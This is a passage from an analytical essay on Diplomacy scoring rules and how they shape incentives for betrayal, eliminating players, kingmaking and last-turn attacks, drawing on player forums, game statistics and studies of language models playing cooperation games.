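| Draw-size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Center-count | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Sum-of-squares | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
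| C-Diplo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tribute | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The C-Diplo row doesn't show that Russia would gain another 25 points by taking a second center from England, which would move Russia into first place. A player comparing gains one center at a time would therefore overlook England, the best target on the board.

Sum-of-squares also changes England's score when other players fight. If Russia takes a center from Italy, England loses 1.4 points without losing anything on the map. A contributor to *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* defends this as the purpose of squaring, since a player trying for a solo wants opponents to stay divided. In *Scoring systems*, teccles (2020) prefers scoring players by their share of centers, with a solo winner taking everything, because transfers between other players then don't affect a player's score, and players can concentrate on winning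 or on their own center counts.

Other designs create a stronger preference for attacking an ally. *Two Tier Scoring* (jay65536 and Mercy, 2019) discusses a 180-point system in which the leader's score depends on its center count and anyone within one center of the leader shares the top tier. When A and B are allied against C and hold 13 centers each to C's 8, A and B each score 61.5. If A takes a center from C, B stays in the top tier and A's score rises by 1.5 points to 63. If A takes the center from B instead, B drops out of the top tier and A's score rises by 10.5 points to 72, a gain seven times as large.

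In the same thread, *Two Tier Scoring* (Restitution, 2020) quotes jay65536's objection to a simpler design that awards points to the largest powers in proportion to their centers. jay65536 argues that the top two would have little reason to fight each other, because neither would care where its next center came from.

For a player who wants a solo, geography can matter more than any of these differences. In Burton's figures for games of all press types, England wins 7 percent of the time overall, but only 3.3 percent when France survives and 3.0 percent when Germany does. It wins 10.1 percent when distant Turkey survives. France's and Germany's centers are on England's side of the main stalemate line, so England usually needs them. These are correlations, and Germany may have survived because England was already doing badly. Still, an English player who spares Germany because Russia's centers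 score slightly better may be giving up the best route to 18 centers.

### Limits of the calculation

The formula treats the draw as certain if A stays loyal, but B may be planning an attack too. In Rosen's simplified three-player model, two partners who attack the third gain 2 points each. If one of them uses the other's support and attacks both players, it gains 3. If there is a 30 percent chance that B will betray A first and leave A with nine centers, loyalty under sum-of-squares is worth 35.5 points instead of 42.0, and A's break-even falls from 27 percent to 19 percent. But waiting may let A prepare a better attack. Even under solo-only scoring, a player with a small chance of winning now should wait if the chance next year is larger.

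Retaliation can make a failed betrayal much worse than the example assumes. A betrayed player may prefer revenge to points, and Rosen notes that players have a reason to appear vengeful even when they are not. Siobhan Nolen told Diplomacy World about persuading a player across the board, in a 2017 tournament game, to betray an ally known for reacting badly. Nolen was counting on the high risk that the betrayal would hand somebody else a solo. The victim immediately threw the game to Nolen, who won a conceded solo and the tournament.

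Hazelton's advice is never to betray anyone who can retaliate. That is too strict if a draw is worth little, but it makes more sense when the gain is small, because the betrayal is then worthwhile only if it is likely to succeed. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, found a similar effect in programs that could make agreements about their moves. Programs that broke agreements had an advantage over those that kept them, but this advantage shrank dramatically when the others were inclined to punish violations.

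Retaliation can also carry over into later games. Birsan considers it bad behavior to bring a grudge into the next round, but expects players to be more cautious with somebody who has betrayed them. RoganJosh says nobody plays for a solo in the first round of a small three-round tournament, because a conspicuous betrayal or an early lead makes a player a target. In a large league with many games, somebody will win solos, so a player who wants to finish first needs them too.

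A reputation penalty is easy to add to the formula, but its size is difficult to choose. If betrayal loses a player 10 points in later games whether or not it succeeds, the numerator grows by 10. On the original 13-13-8 board, the break-even then rises from 0 to 15 percent under draw-size scoring and from 27 to 40 percent under sum-of-squares.

Players also have to estimate p, and they have little data for doing so. Burton's 46.7 percent rate for full-press games comes to less than 7 percent per player, but that is an average from the start of the game, and A already has 13 centers. A contributor to *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* analyzed 179 games and found that a leader's final sum-of-squares share was closely related to whether the game ended in a solo, while the number of eliminated players was not. Some of that relationship is automatic, because a soloist must have at least 18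 centers. The contributor suggested testing positions from the middle of games, which would be more useful for estimating p.

Experience may also bias the estimate. According to *Winning Diplomacy*, many newer players learned to do well in time-limited tournament games but not how to complete a solo. They may underestimate their chances, or their low estimates may be correct because they lack the skill. Recruiting help can also make a betrayal less likely to succeed, because, as *Stabbing Made Easy* warns, somebody is always happy to tell the intended victim. Under sum-of-squares, if A attacks expecting a 35 percent chance and the real figure is 20 percent, it loses almost 6 points on average compared with staying loyal. Some players don't calculate at all, and one participant in the JECE and RoganJosh discussion considers sum-of-squares too complicated for simple rules of thumb.

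Finally, the formula assumes that players care only about their average score. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduces a variant for testing cooperation between language models, also considers scoring each player by the square root of its center count after a fixed number of turns. Each additional center is then worth less than the one before, so an even chance of gaining or losing a center lowers the average score. In the 13-13-8 example, the break-even is 44 percent when an 18-center win counts only as 18 centers, and it rises to 49 percent with square-root scoring. The paper predicts that players would take the unowned centers and then mostly stay put until near the end.

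Tournament standings can give players the opposite incentive. If A enters the last round needing more than 42 points to win the tournament and cares only about first place, the sum-of-squares draw is worthless to it. A should then attack if doing so gives it any chance of a solo, as it would under solo-only scoring.

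## When draws, eliminations and kingmaking pay

Most players in Diplomacy never have a realistic chance of a solo win, but their moves still help decide the result. They can eliminate a weak survivor so that fewer players share the draw, help hold a line against the leader, or let the leader win. The scoring rule determines how much each option is worth.

### Reducing the draw

Under draw-size scoring, eliminating a survivor leaves more points for the others. Players call this whittling. On the board where England has 12 centers, Russia 9, Turkey 8 and Italy 5, a four-way draw gives each power 100/4 = 25 points. If the other three eliminate Italy and then draw, each gets 100/3 = 33.3, no matter who takes Italy's centers.

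Under sum-of-squares, the scores depend heavily on how those centers are divided. Suppose England and Russia take two each and Turkey takes one, which makes the board 14-11-9. The squares are now 196, 121 and 81, which total 398. Turkey had 64/314 of the points, or 20.4 percent, and now has 81/398, which is also 20.4 percent. The extra center and the neighbor's elimination did not raise Turkey's share, because its square grew by only 17 while England's grew by 52 and Russia's by 40.

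The first three columns of the table show how each score changes after this division. The last column shows what happens to England if Russia takes two of the centers, Turkey takes three and England gets none.

| Rule | England (+2 centers) | Russia (+2) | Turkey (+1) | England if it gets none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw-size | +8.3 | +8.3 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| Center-count | +5.9 | +5.9 | +2.9 | 0 |
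| Sum-of-squares | +3.4 | +4.6 | 0 | −8.6 |
| C-Diplo | +2 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Tribute | +5.5 | +5.5 | +4.5 | −0.5 |

Sum-of-squares scoring therefore gives a leader a reason to protect Italy from the other powers, while a leader under draw-size scoring should want Italy eliminated.

When players who have no chance of winning try to eliminate an ally, they risk letting the leader solo. Going from a four-way to a three-way draw gains 8.3 points and risks 25, so the attempt must succeed at least 75 percent of the time. The threshold is 67 percent when starting from a three-way draw and 80 percent from a five-way one. Under sum-of-squares, Russia would need an 85 percent chance of success to justify eliminating Italy on the example board. RoganJosh (2021), in *How often do games draw?*, advises players in this position to take the larger draw if there is no time limit and they risk losing to a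 solo. An earlier RoganJosh post there gives a rule of thumb for the four-way case. If the leader can solo by getting one fifty-fifty guess about the defenders' moves right, the other players should leave the small power alone. If the leader needs two correct guesses, eliminating the small power breaks even, and if the leader needs three, it is worth the risk.

The leader doesn't face this risk and may try to tempt the others into it. In one webDiplomacy game, four opponents had stopped Turkey at a stalemate line in 1909. Turkey, with 16 centers, kept pulling its units back, hoping that the others would eliminate one of themselves or attack Turkey and reopen the fight. RoganJosh thought that eliminating Germany would probably have worked more than 80 percent of the time, enough to justify it. But it needed Russia's help, and the Russian player refused on principle. The game ended when moderators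 made Turkey accept a five-way draw. Germany's player, teccles, had been fairly sure of being eliminated and thought many people in that position would have given Turkey the win.

The players RoganJosh and teccles disagree about whether messages make whittling safer, and neither gives figures. RoganJosh thinks they do, because the defenders can coordinate and demand that the leader move units away first. teccles thinks the risk is higher in full-press games, because the leader's potential helper can also negotiate and can insist that its allies commit only the minimum force to the line.

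Calhamer warned that with equal shares, three or four players might forget about winning and simply knock out the others. They would then probably draw, because none of them had tried to weaken the other survivors. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, captainmeme argues that the rulebook never asked for smaller draws. On this reading, "share equally" means that every survivor gets the same result, worth perhaps 10 points against 100 for a solo, however many survivors there are. That removes the reward for eliminating players to shrink the draw, but the total points awarded in a game then vary with the size of the draw. Captainmeme accepts that this would distort an online ranking by favoring people who play more games. An experiment that gives every model the same number of games avoids that problem.

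*How often do games draw?* proposes a scoring rule that keeps the total constant. Each player stakes the same amount, and a soloist takes everything. A draw returns all seven stakes, even to eliminated players, so each player gets 14.3 on a scale of 100. Nobody gains by eliminating a survivor, but a solo leaves every other player with nothing. The drawback is that survival has no value in itself. For example, Italy would do better to sacrifice its last unit than to let England win.

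### What kingmaking costs

Suppose that Russia, Turkey and Italy need each other to stop England. Italy cannot win, but it can leave the line and let England reach 18 centers. The table compares Italy's score if the line holds with its score if England solos with exactly 18 centers and Italy finishes with five or seven.

| Rule | Draw at 12-9-8-5 | England solos, Italy has 5 | England solos, Italy has 7 |
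|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw-size | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum-of-squares | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Center-count, solo takes all | 14.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C-Diplo | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tribute | 15.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Center-count, losers keep points | 14.7 | 14.7 | 20.6 |
| As above, but draws split equally | 25 | 14.7 | 20.6 |

If Italy lets England win, it loses 25 points under draw-size scoring, 8 under sum-of-squares and none under solo-only. Since the choice doesn't affect Italy's score under solo-only, Italy may decide based on a grudge or a favor.

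Italy can profit from England's solo if the losers keep their center-count points. England offers to let Italy grow from five centers to seven at Russia's and Turkey's expense, and Italy gains 5.9 points by accepting. England loses nothing as long as it still reaches 18 centers. In the last row, where draws are split equally, Italy would need nine centers to beat its 25-point share.

Kingmaking can also benefit Italy if it cares about its place in a tournament. *Tournament Scoring* points out that under center-based rules, a player who gives another player the win may lose few points while other rivals lose many. Under sum-of-squares, a solo by England would cause Italy to lose 8 points, Turkey 20.4 and Russia 25.8. Giving England the win therefore helps Italy if Russia is its closest rival in the standings and England is too far behind for a solo to matter.

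These losses apply only if Italy is sure to survive when the line holds. If it thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of surviving, holding the line is worth an expected 5 points under draw-size scoring and 1.6 under sum-of-squares. Italy has the most to lose by kingmaking under draw-size scoring, but each of its allies also gains 8.3 points under that system by eliminating it. Once Italy expects them to try, it loses most of its reason to cooperate.

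A leader can exploit this. In *Whittling the Draw Size and the Win Only School*, Birsan describes a board where the leader has 15 centers, one large opponent has 10, and four small powers have 3, 3, 2 and 1. Birsan advises the leader to encourage the large opponent to cut its partners out of the draw, then truthfully tell those partners what their ally is planning. The leader should offer to "beat" the traitor and avoid the word "win". If the first victim doesn't switch sides, its elimination helps persuade the next.

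One contributor to *How often do games draw?*, who mostly plays no-press games in private groups, says that solos there come only from blunders or from players who were about to be cut out of the draw. Another argues that a French player left with only Spain and Portugal would probably hold the line under draw-size scoring, but might hand someone else the win under sum-of-squares because France would have so little to lose. The reply is that a power this small rarely survives under draw-size scoring, unless its opponents care more about fair play than points.

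A small power can also threaten kingmaking to get something for itself. In the jay65536 and Mercy discussion, Restitution considers a 16-16-2 draw that gives the smallest player only 6 percent of the points, and says that player should extort centers from the larger powers. Under center-count scoring with a solo taking everything, a large power loses 2.9 points by giving up one center and 47.1 if its rival solos. It should give up the center if it thinks there is more than a one-in-sixteen chance that refusing will lead to a solo by its rival. Under draw-size scoring, the smallest player already has a third of the points and would gain nothing from more centers, so it only needs to survive.

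Low scores may also make players stop trying. In *How often do games draw?*, swordsman3003 calls this the worst problem in online Diplomacy and blames rules that leave a crippled power with almost nothing to play for. Under sum-of-squares, a player with three centers has a strong incentive to give up and start another game. An agent entered in a single experimental game lacks part of that incentive because it has no next game to start.

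Some human players choose their own objectives regardless of the scoring rule. When an opponent tried to whittle down the draw, Birsan, who began playing in the 1960s, would try to make it as large as possible. He also sometimes tried to get an Austrian or Turkish unit to Edinburgh for fun.

### Second place or a draw

Kingmaking is more attractive to larger powers too if they see finishing second as an achievement. Calhamer described a long argument between "Win Only" players, who try to draw if they can't win, and "Strong Second" players, who also value a high place behind a winner. The name "Win Only" is misleading, because Birsan's New York group used it for the view that a draw was worth no more than any other failure to win.

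Calhamer favored a draw over finishing second to a solo. He reasoned that a solo represents the conquest of the whole board, so the runner-up is only the last or largest power to fall. He conceded that it is easy to prefer second place with ten centers to early elimination, but argued that the runner-up would normally lead the final resistance and so bears some of the blame when it fails.

There is also a practical objection to letting players aim for second place. A leader who wants to win cannot give a rival a draw, but can freely offer second place, and has most reason to offer it to the most dangerous opponent. Arkenstone Publishing argues that the leader will even keep this promise, because the leader loses nothing by doing so, and that the game breaks as a result.

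The case for second place is mostly about what makes a game worth playing. In *Is There Too Much Emphasis on Winning?*, Walker describes taking over an Austria with one dislodged army while Russia and Turkey were overrunning the board. Walker allied with Russia, persuaded it to betray Turkey, recovered the Austrian homeland and finished second with six centers after helping Russia win. Most rules in the table would give this result zero. Center-count scoring would give it 17.6 points if losers keep their points. Walker's example shows that a runner-up can play well, but Calhamer's objection concerns players who could still have stopped the winner, and a one-unit Austria probably could not have.

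Whether players prefer a draw to second place affects what counts as sensible play. Hucknall argues in *A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw* that nobody should win if everyone submits orders and always plays for the best result still available, but this assumes that players prefer the draw. For a runner-up who doesn't, playing for the best available result can mean helping the leader.

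Under the old webDiplomacy rule, as JECE describes it, draws were split equally but the losers of a solo kept points for their centers. In the JECE and RoganJosh discussion, Theodoric imagines Germany on 16 centers, Italy on 14 and France on 4. Each gets 33.3 percent for a three-way draw. If Germany and Italy each take two of France's centers, Germany wins with 18 and gets 52.9 percent, while Italy finishes with 16 and gets 47.1. Italy gains almost 14 percentage points by losing. France, expecting to be crushed, might as well attack Italy and leave Spain and Portugal open to Germany.

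JECE replies that this underestimates what a small power can do by playing the larger ones off against each other, and that Germany and Italy would want to eliminate France under draw-size scoring too. The second point is true but leaves out the risk. Under draw-size scoring, Italy would gain 16.7 points from a two-way draw but lose all 33.3 if Germany soloed, so it needs at least a two-thirds chance of success to justify the attempt. Under the old rule, a German solo would also have left Italy better off. Theodoric had never played under the old rule, and acknowledges that people who care about winning for its own sake might behave better than one would expect from the points.

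Later in the JECE and RoganJosh discussion, pyxxy quotes captainmeme's claim that a player behind a stalemate line would always benefit from giving away the win under this rule. That claim is too strong, because in Calhamer's game at 17-11-6, the second player would have dropped to ten centers and 29.4 percent by doing so, which is less than an equal share of a three-way draw.

### Equal credit for holding the line

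Center-based scores can also divide the players trying to stop a leader. In the game in *Scoring Draws*, five powers held a line against France, and the centers ended up divided 17-6-4-3-2-2. David Norman, who played Austria, was not convinced that Italy, with six centers, had done three times as well as Russia, with two. Both had the same choice between holding the line together and letting France win. Sum-of-squares would give Italy 10.1 points and Russia 1.1, a ratio of nine to one.

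Norman also objects that scoring by centers encourages the defenders to fight each other. If Italy took a center from Russia, its sum-of-squares score would rise from 10.1 to 13.3. The attack would be worthwhile if the chance of it giving France a solo win were below about 24 percent. Under center-count scoring where a solo winner takes all the points, that chance would have to be below 14 percent. Under draw-size scoring, Italy would gain nothing unless it went on to eliminate Russia.

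Norman suggests scoring alliances instead, where an alliance is one or more powers able to protect themselves from everyone else. Each alliance gets an equal share of the draw and divides it equally among its members. France would get 50 points and the five defenders 10 each. In a 17-17 draw, both players would get 50. The difficult case is a board with England on 14, Russia on 13 and Italy on 7. Italy couldn't resist both neighbors by force but survives because it can threaten to give the game to whichever one doesn't attack. Norman counts Italy as a separate alliance and gives it a third of the points.

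This deals with the unfairness better than any of the center-based rules, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to decide which players belong to which alliance. Norman would have the players vote on it, which gives them one more thing to bargain over. In a game stopped at an end year, an experimenter would have to judge which groups could have held out.

### What human games show

Measuring how the incentives affect real games is much harder than calculating them. *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, which nopunin10did posted in February 2019, analyzed 179 games to test whether eliminations are associated with solos. Nopunin10did had already collected the games, all full-press, from PlayDip, a site that used draw-size scoring for all rated games. The analysis used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a solo change with another quantity, such as the number of powers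 eliminated by the end.

About half the games ended in a solo. Neither the number of eliminated powers (p = 0.31) nor the hypothetical draw-size score (p = 0.89) had a statistically significant relationship with whether a game ended in a solo. The leader's share under sum-of-squares was strongly related to a solo, partly by definition. The fitted odds of a solo were even when that share was about 63 percent.

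The study gives some support to the complaint that eliminating players to shrink a draw doesn't bring anyone closer to winning, but the sample is too small to settle it. The estimate is compatible with each elimination doing anything from lowering the odds of a solo win by about 12 percent to raising them by about 50 percent. Every game also used the same scoring rule, so the sample can't show whether changing the rule would change how people play.

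WebDiplomacy allows a more direct comparison because it dropped the rule that let losers keep points. If JECE's description is right, the old rule and draw-size scoring treated draws the same way and differed only after a solo. In December 2020, teccles searched the site's finished games and counted the solos under each system, reporting the results in *How often do games draw?* High-stakes games are those in which each player bet more than 100 of the site's points, a rough sign of experience.

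| Games | Losers keep points: share ending in a solo | Draw-size: share ending in a solo |
|---|---|---|
| Games with messages, all | 63.5% of 27,084 | 42.2% of 12,725 |
| Games with messages, high stakes | 60.6% of 406 | 20.3% of 281 |
| No-press, all | 69% | 44% |
| No-press, high stakes | 75% of 67 | 32% |

The difference is in the direction you would expect from the incentives. President Eden, another contributor, remembers that under the old rule a player with 14 or 15 centers could easily win if the runner-up had ten or more, because the runner-up had little reason to fight for a draw.

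But players weren't assigned to these rules at random. The old rule was the site's default for a long time, according to JECE, so it probably attracted more beginners who hadn't thought about scoring. Beginners miss turns and don't know the stalemate lines, which makes solos easier under any rule. The old rule's games are also older on average. When teccles split the old rule's games with messages into two halves by date, the solo rate was about 70 percent in the earlier half and about 50 percent in the later half. That drop under a single rule is almost as large as the 21-point gap between the two rules.

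Among the more experienced players in high-stakes games, the gap grows to 40 points in games with messages. If inexperience explained the whole gap, it should have shrunk. This is the best evidence here that the rule itself mattered, although experienced players who chose the old rule may have liked decisive games, and looking only at high-stakes games doesn't remove the difference in dates.

No-press games ended in solo wins 50.1 percent of the time under sum-of-squares scoring, compared with 44 percent under draw-size scoring. Small powers may have given up more readily under sum-of-squares, but the players again chose the scoring rule, so differences between the groups could also explain the gap.

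In another set of webDiplomacy figures, the share of games that end in a win differs greatly depending on which games are counted. In *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?* (2021), a contributor lists how often each power won or drew in 37,831 ranked games. The wins add up to about 59 percent of games. In 295 high-stakes games under draw-size scoring, they add up to 24 percent. The contributor warns that the spreadsheets may contain errors and that the larger set may include games from before the site had a draw button.

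The same figures give a rough check on whittling. Dividing the number of times players shared a draw by the number of drawn games gives an average of about 3.5 survivors in the full set and 3.6 in the high-stakes games. So experienced players under draw-size scoring did not end up in especially small draws, despite the reward for eliminating someone. They may have judged the risk too high, or their opponents may have been better at staying alive.

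Selection also affects how to interpret a player's record. According to figures in *How often do games draw?*, the ten highest-rated players on webDiplomacy won 28 percent of their games on average, while each seat in high-stakes draw-size games won a solo only about 3 percent of the time. The top players' totals include games against weaker opponents. An experimenter can avoid much of this uncertainty by using the same models under both rules and randomly assigning a rule to each game.

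## Choosing the end year and deciding whether to announce it

The games in webDiplomacy's records ran until somebody won or the players agreed to stop. Experiments with language models usually stop at a fixed year instead, so games that a player would have won later end as draws. If the players know which turn is the last, they can also attack an ally on it without fear of retaliation. Keeping the end year secret prevents planned last-turn attacks, but games cut off before a solo win still end as draws.

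### Solos lost to an early stop

Suppose two models play 20 games each. Model X wins eight solos, all between 1912 and 1918, and model Y wins four, all by 1909. If play can continue until 1920, X has twice as many solos as Y. If the experimenter stops every game after 1910, X has none and Y still has four, so the ranking under solo-only scoring reverses. Rules that score draws give X partial credit. If X has 14 centers when a game stops and two opponents have 10 each, X gets 49.5 points under sum-of-squares scoring, 41.2 under center-count scoring and 33.3 under draw-size scoring, instead of the 100 it would have received for winning later.

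*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) suggests how much run length can matter for language models, although its agents cooperate on tasks rather than play Diplomacy. The main experiment lasted 20 rounds, and the researchers repeated it with 10 and 30. The models' ranking mostly stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed a lot. With 10 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 completed 75.6 tasks on average and GPT-5-mini 65.8. With 30 rounds, they completed 215.0 and 122.6. OpenAI's o3 completed only 15.2 tasks with 10 rounds but 80.0 with 30, apparently because it needed time to recover from poor coordination at the start. An early end year in Diplomacy could also underrate a model that starts badly but recovers.

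Stopping early may also favor some powers over others. In *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments*, Townsend says Russia wins more often than any other power in postal games, which players finish, but ranks only in the middle in tournaments, most of which have a time limit. Townsend attributes this partly to Russia being unable to force a win before time runs out. But Russia also depends on keeping two alliances going at once, which Townsend thinks is easier by post, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit. If each model plays all seven powers equally often, this bias affects every model's schedule equally. If the model under test always plays the same power, the results describe how well it plays that power in a game of that length.

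Games can also be stopped early by accident. In the tournament where Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agents against people, the contractor ended roughly the first 80 games earlier than the researchers' criteria allowed, and too many of them finished between 1909 and 1911. Squared shares give every unfinished game a score, so no one could have detected the problem from the scores alone.

A very late limit avoids most of these difficulties. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), games between bots ended in a draw only if nobody had won by 1935. An experimenter who can't run games that long can at least report how far they had progressed. A comment under the essay by Arkenstone Publishing suggests adding up the differences in center count between every pair of players. The total is 6 at the start of a game, 124 when four powers hold 12, 9, 8 and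 5 centers, and 160 after a solo with 18, 10 and 6. A low average would show that most games stopped while power was still widely spread. A high average is harder to interpret, because a 17-17 deadlock totals 170, which is more than the solo in this example.

### Backward induction from a known last turn

Researchers often study the effect of a known ending with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses a ten-round version. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, so a player trying to maximize their own points will cooperate only to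 influence later rounds.

Backward induction solves such a game by starting at the last round. No rounds follow round 10, so both players defect. In round 9, both know they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Cooperating can't earn a reward and defecting can't bring extra punishment, so they defect in round 9 as well. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Two players who reason this way finish with 10 points each, while two who cooperated throughout would have had 30 each.

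The argument looks similar for two Diplomacy allies in a game that everyone knows will end after autumn 1910. On the last turn, either ally can take a center from the other, who has no time to take it back. If each expects the other to attack in 1910 regardless, neither has much reason to be loyal in 1909, and attacking first may leave the other too weak to strike. In principle, the alliance should collapse long before 1910.

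Several features of Diplomacy weaken this conclusion. First, it holds only if a player can gain something by betraying an ally on the last turn. Under draw-size scoring, taking one of B's centers earns A nothing if B survives, so A has no reason to betray B in 1910, and B has no reason to strike first in 1909.

Diplomacy also differs from a repeated prisoner's dilemma in that earlier moves affect the last turn. If A attacks B in 1909, B has all of 1910 to respond and can use its remaining units to help A's enemies. A player with nothing left to win can still use its final orders for revenge without lowering its score. For example, a small power sure of its share of a draw can support an attack on whoever betrayed it. Only an attack made in the final orders is therefore completely safe from retaliation.

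Defenders can also prepare. Unless fleets carry an army across the sea, a unit must start the last turn next to a center to capture it, and getting there often takes a visible move in the spring. If B sees two of A's units arrive at the border, it can keep one unit in the threatened center and support it with another, but then it can't use either unit elsewhere. An announced end year may therefore lead to guarded borders and fewer joint attacks in the last few years, as well as more betrayals, so an experimenter who counts only betrayals would miss part of the effect.

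Finally, players may not reason back very far. When people play prisoner's dilemmas of known length, about 10 to 20 percent still cooperate in the final round, according to Affonso. Another game roughly measures how many steps of reasoning people take. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Unlimited reasoning leads to zero, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites first guesses averaging about 37, which fits players who start from 50 and take one or two steps. In Diplomacy, an ally who thinks one step ahead might attack on the last turn, and someone who expects this might attack a turn earlier, but few players would reason all the way back to 1901.

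### The last autumn turn under each rule

The value of a last-turn attack depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that before the final autumn A has 15 centers, B has 10, C has 8 and D has 1. The table shows what B gains by taking one center from its ally C, what B gains by taking D's only center, and what A gains by capturing three centers and winning.

| Rule | B takes one center from C | B eliminates D | A takes three centers and solos |
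|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-only | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Draw-size | 0 | 8.3 | 75 |
| Center-count, solo takes all | 2.9 | 2.9 | 55.9 |
| Center-count, losers keep points | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| Sum-of-squares | 4.9 | 3.9 | 42.3 |
| C-Diplo | 1 | 1 | 46 |
| Tribute | 1 | 6.5 | 41.5 |

Earlier in the game, the risk of retaliation can outweigh such small gains, as it did on the 13-13-8 board, but nobody can retaliate on the last autumn turn. If A has a unit it doesn't need for defense, any chance of taking the center justifies attacking. If attacking would leave one of A's own centers unguarded, A should compare the chance of gaining a center with the chance of losing one, because B may be attacking too.

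Under draw-size scoring, an ally is safe on the last turn only if it would survive an attack. D, with one center, is in more danger than in earlier years, when attacking D could have let A win while B and C were busy. In the final autumn, A can win only by capturing three centers at once. If B and C can see that A's units cannot do this, they can attack D without that risk.

Under C-Diplo, if C took one center from B, they would tie for second place on nine centers and C would gain 4.5 points. If C took two, it would pass B and gain 9 points. A player one or two centers behind a rival therefore has a strong reason to save an attack for the end.

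Players can also arrange last-turn captures together. Townsend reports seeing one player collude with another to collect five or six centers on the final move, and seeing a player who was certain to win delay the end to look for more centers. To discourage both, Townsend's system counts at most 18 of a player's centers. Without a cap, and if the losers of a solo keep their points, a winner who goes from 18 centers to 23 gains 14.7 points on a 100-point scale. The partner who gives up the five centers loses the same amount, so it needs some other reason to help.

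Under sum-of-squares scoring, this kind of gift can raise the two players' combined score even without a solo. Suppose England has 12 centers, Russia 9, Turkey 8 and Italy 5, and England has enough units in place to take all five Italian centers if Italy lets it. England's score rises from 45.9 to 66.6 and Italy's falls from 8.0 to zero, so the pair gains almost 13 points at the expense of Russia and Turkey. Under center-count scoring, their combined score would not change. If one model controls several powers, or if an experiment ranks teams, sum-of-squares therefore gives the partners a reason to sacrifice one power for another.

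The Arkenstone Publishing essay, written by someone who had judged several tournaments, comes close to calling time-limited Diplomacy, with its "last year mad centre grab", a variant of the game. It suggests adding a peace conference near the end, or letting players form unbreakable alliances for the last couple of years, so that diplomacy would still affect the final position. It concedes that this might be too complicated for a tournament. Either change would make the results harder to compare with those of ordinary Diplomacy.

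### A random ending

An experimenter can avoid a known last turn by deciding at random after each year whether the game continues. Let d be the probability that it does. Suppose a betrayal gains g centers now, and retaliation takes away l centers in every later year. The game reaches the next year with probability d, the year after that with probability d², and so on, so the expected loss is

l × (d + d² + d³ + …) = l × d/(1 − d)

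Suppose a betrayal gains g centers and then loses l centers a year to retaliation, and d is the probability that the game continues after each year. The game then lasts d/(1 − d) more years on average, so retaliation deters the betrayal if ld/(1 − d) is at least g, or equivalently if d is at least g/(g + l). A betrayal that gains two centers and then loses one a year breaks even when d is 2/3, because the game then lasts two more years on average.

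With a known end in 1910, the same betrayal loses a net one center in 1907, breaks even in 1908, gains one in 1909 and gains two in 1910. With a random ending, the expected result is the same every year. If d is 0.9, the game lasts another nine years on average, and the betrayer can expect to gain two centers and lose nine, if it has that many to lose and the retaliation continues.

Retaliation often stops sooner. If B can keep it up for only two years, A's expected loss at d = 0.9 is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 centers, which is less than the two centers A gains by the betrayal. With three years of retaliation, the expected loss is 2.44 centers, which is more than the gain. The formula also doesn't cover bids for a solo, because a successful one ends the game before anyone can retaliate. It counts centers, so it applies directly only to center-count scoring. Under other rules, an experimenter would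 have to convert the gains and losses into points.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used random endings in prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and simple programs. They told the models that each round had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of being the last, depending on the tournament. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gains 2 points in that round but loses 2 points in each later round if the partner never forgives it. Permanent retaliation therefore deters defection if the chance of continuing is at least one half, as it was in all but the 75 percent setting.

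The models mentioned the horizon when explaining their moves, but they did not necessarily calculate its effect correctly. In one example, Gemini defected, saying that a 25 percent chance of ending was a reason to favor short-term points. If its opponent had retaliated permanently, Gemini would have lost an average of 6 points, three times what it stood to gain by defecting against a cooperative partner. But Gemini also expected its opponent to defect, which was a better reason for defecting.

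### How language models behave near an announced end

Most of the evidence about language models and known endings comes from games much simpler than Diplomacy. In the most direct comparison, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models in prisoner's dilemmas, telling them either the exact number of rounds or a probability of continuing that produced the same average length. In the four-round version, the models cooperated 24.0 percent of the time with a known end and 37.8 percent with a random one. In the earlier study of people that the paper replicated, the figures were 21.4 and 37.6 percent.

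The models resemble people partly because the results are averaged across models that behaved differently. Claude 3.5 cooperated 30.5 percent of the time with a known end and 98.7 percent with a random one, and Claude 3.7 went from 40.6 to 65.9 percent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less when the end was random, and two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly cooperated in either case. The models may also have reacted to the wording more than to the incentives. They cooperated 33.3 percent of the time when told there was a zero chance of another round, but 16.2 percent when told there was a single round, although the two games are identical. Raising the chance of continuing from 50 to 75 percent barely changed how often the models cooperated but increased cooperation among people by ten points.

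Affonso tested 25 models and stated the length of each game in the prompt. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in the first round, stayed above 54 percent through round 9, and never cooperated in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 99 to 100 percent and still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in round 10, far more than people do. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7 percent throughout, so its cooperation could hardly fall at the end.

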